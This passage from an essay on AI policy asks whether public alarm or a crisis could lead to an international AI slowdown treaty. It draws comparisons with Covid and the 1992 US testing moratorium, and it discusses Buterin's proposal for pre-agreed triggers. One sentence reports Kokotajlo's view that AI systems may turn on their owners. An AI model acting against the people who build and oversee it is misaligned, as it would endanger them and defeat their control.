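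Public concern could therefore grow faster than it did over nuclear weapons. Paul Roetzer, the head of SmarterX, expected AI to play a role in the 2026 midterm elections and to dominate in 2028. There was little sign of this in the midterms, though one election is a weak test when the technology is changing this quickly.

If public concern grew faster, a treaty would not necessarily come sooner. Job losses lead most naturally to demands for income support, and a visible company is an obvious target for domestic regulation. A government can do either without China's agreement. The best argument for an international deal is that AI may endanger the country that builds it, a risk Kokotajlo stresses. He thinks an AI system is far more likely to turn on its owner than a nuclear weapon is to explode by accident. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to stop even without protests, and protest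 might help mainly by making them pay attention to the evidence.

Mowshowitz points to Covid as proof that policies can move from unthinkable to normal within weeks. Governments closed businesses, confined people to their homes and handed out trillions of dollars. But each government mostly made these decisions for its own country. The members of the World Health Organization did not adopt an agreement on future pandemics until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Covid is therefore good evidence that governments could respond suddenly to AI at home, but it gives little reason to expect a sudden treaty.

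A crisis is more useful to people who already have a proposal. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. The American testing moratorium of 1992 supports this, since the campaigners' allies in Congress had a proposal ready when the Cold War ended.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests a way to prepare for such a moment. In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, he proposes that supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown agree in advance on events that would justify reconsidering the idea, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Both sides could accept this, because sceptics expect the events never to happen and people worried about AI expect that they will.

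Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would keep the promise, since people have repeatedly ignored AI warning signs they once treated as red lines. A law would be harder to ignore than an informal agreement. The 1992 moratorium law set conditions of this kind in advance, but it bound only the United States. China would have to agree before the crisis to a similar trigger for a joint slowdown.
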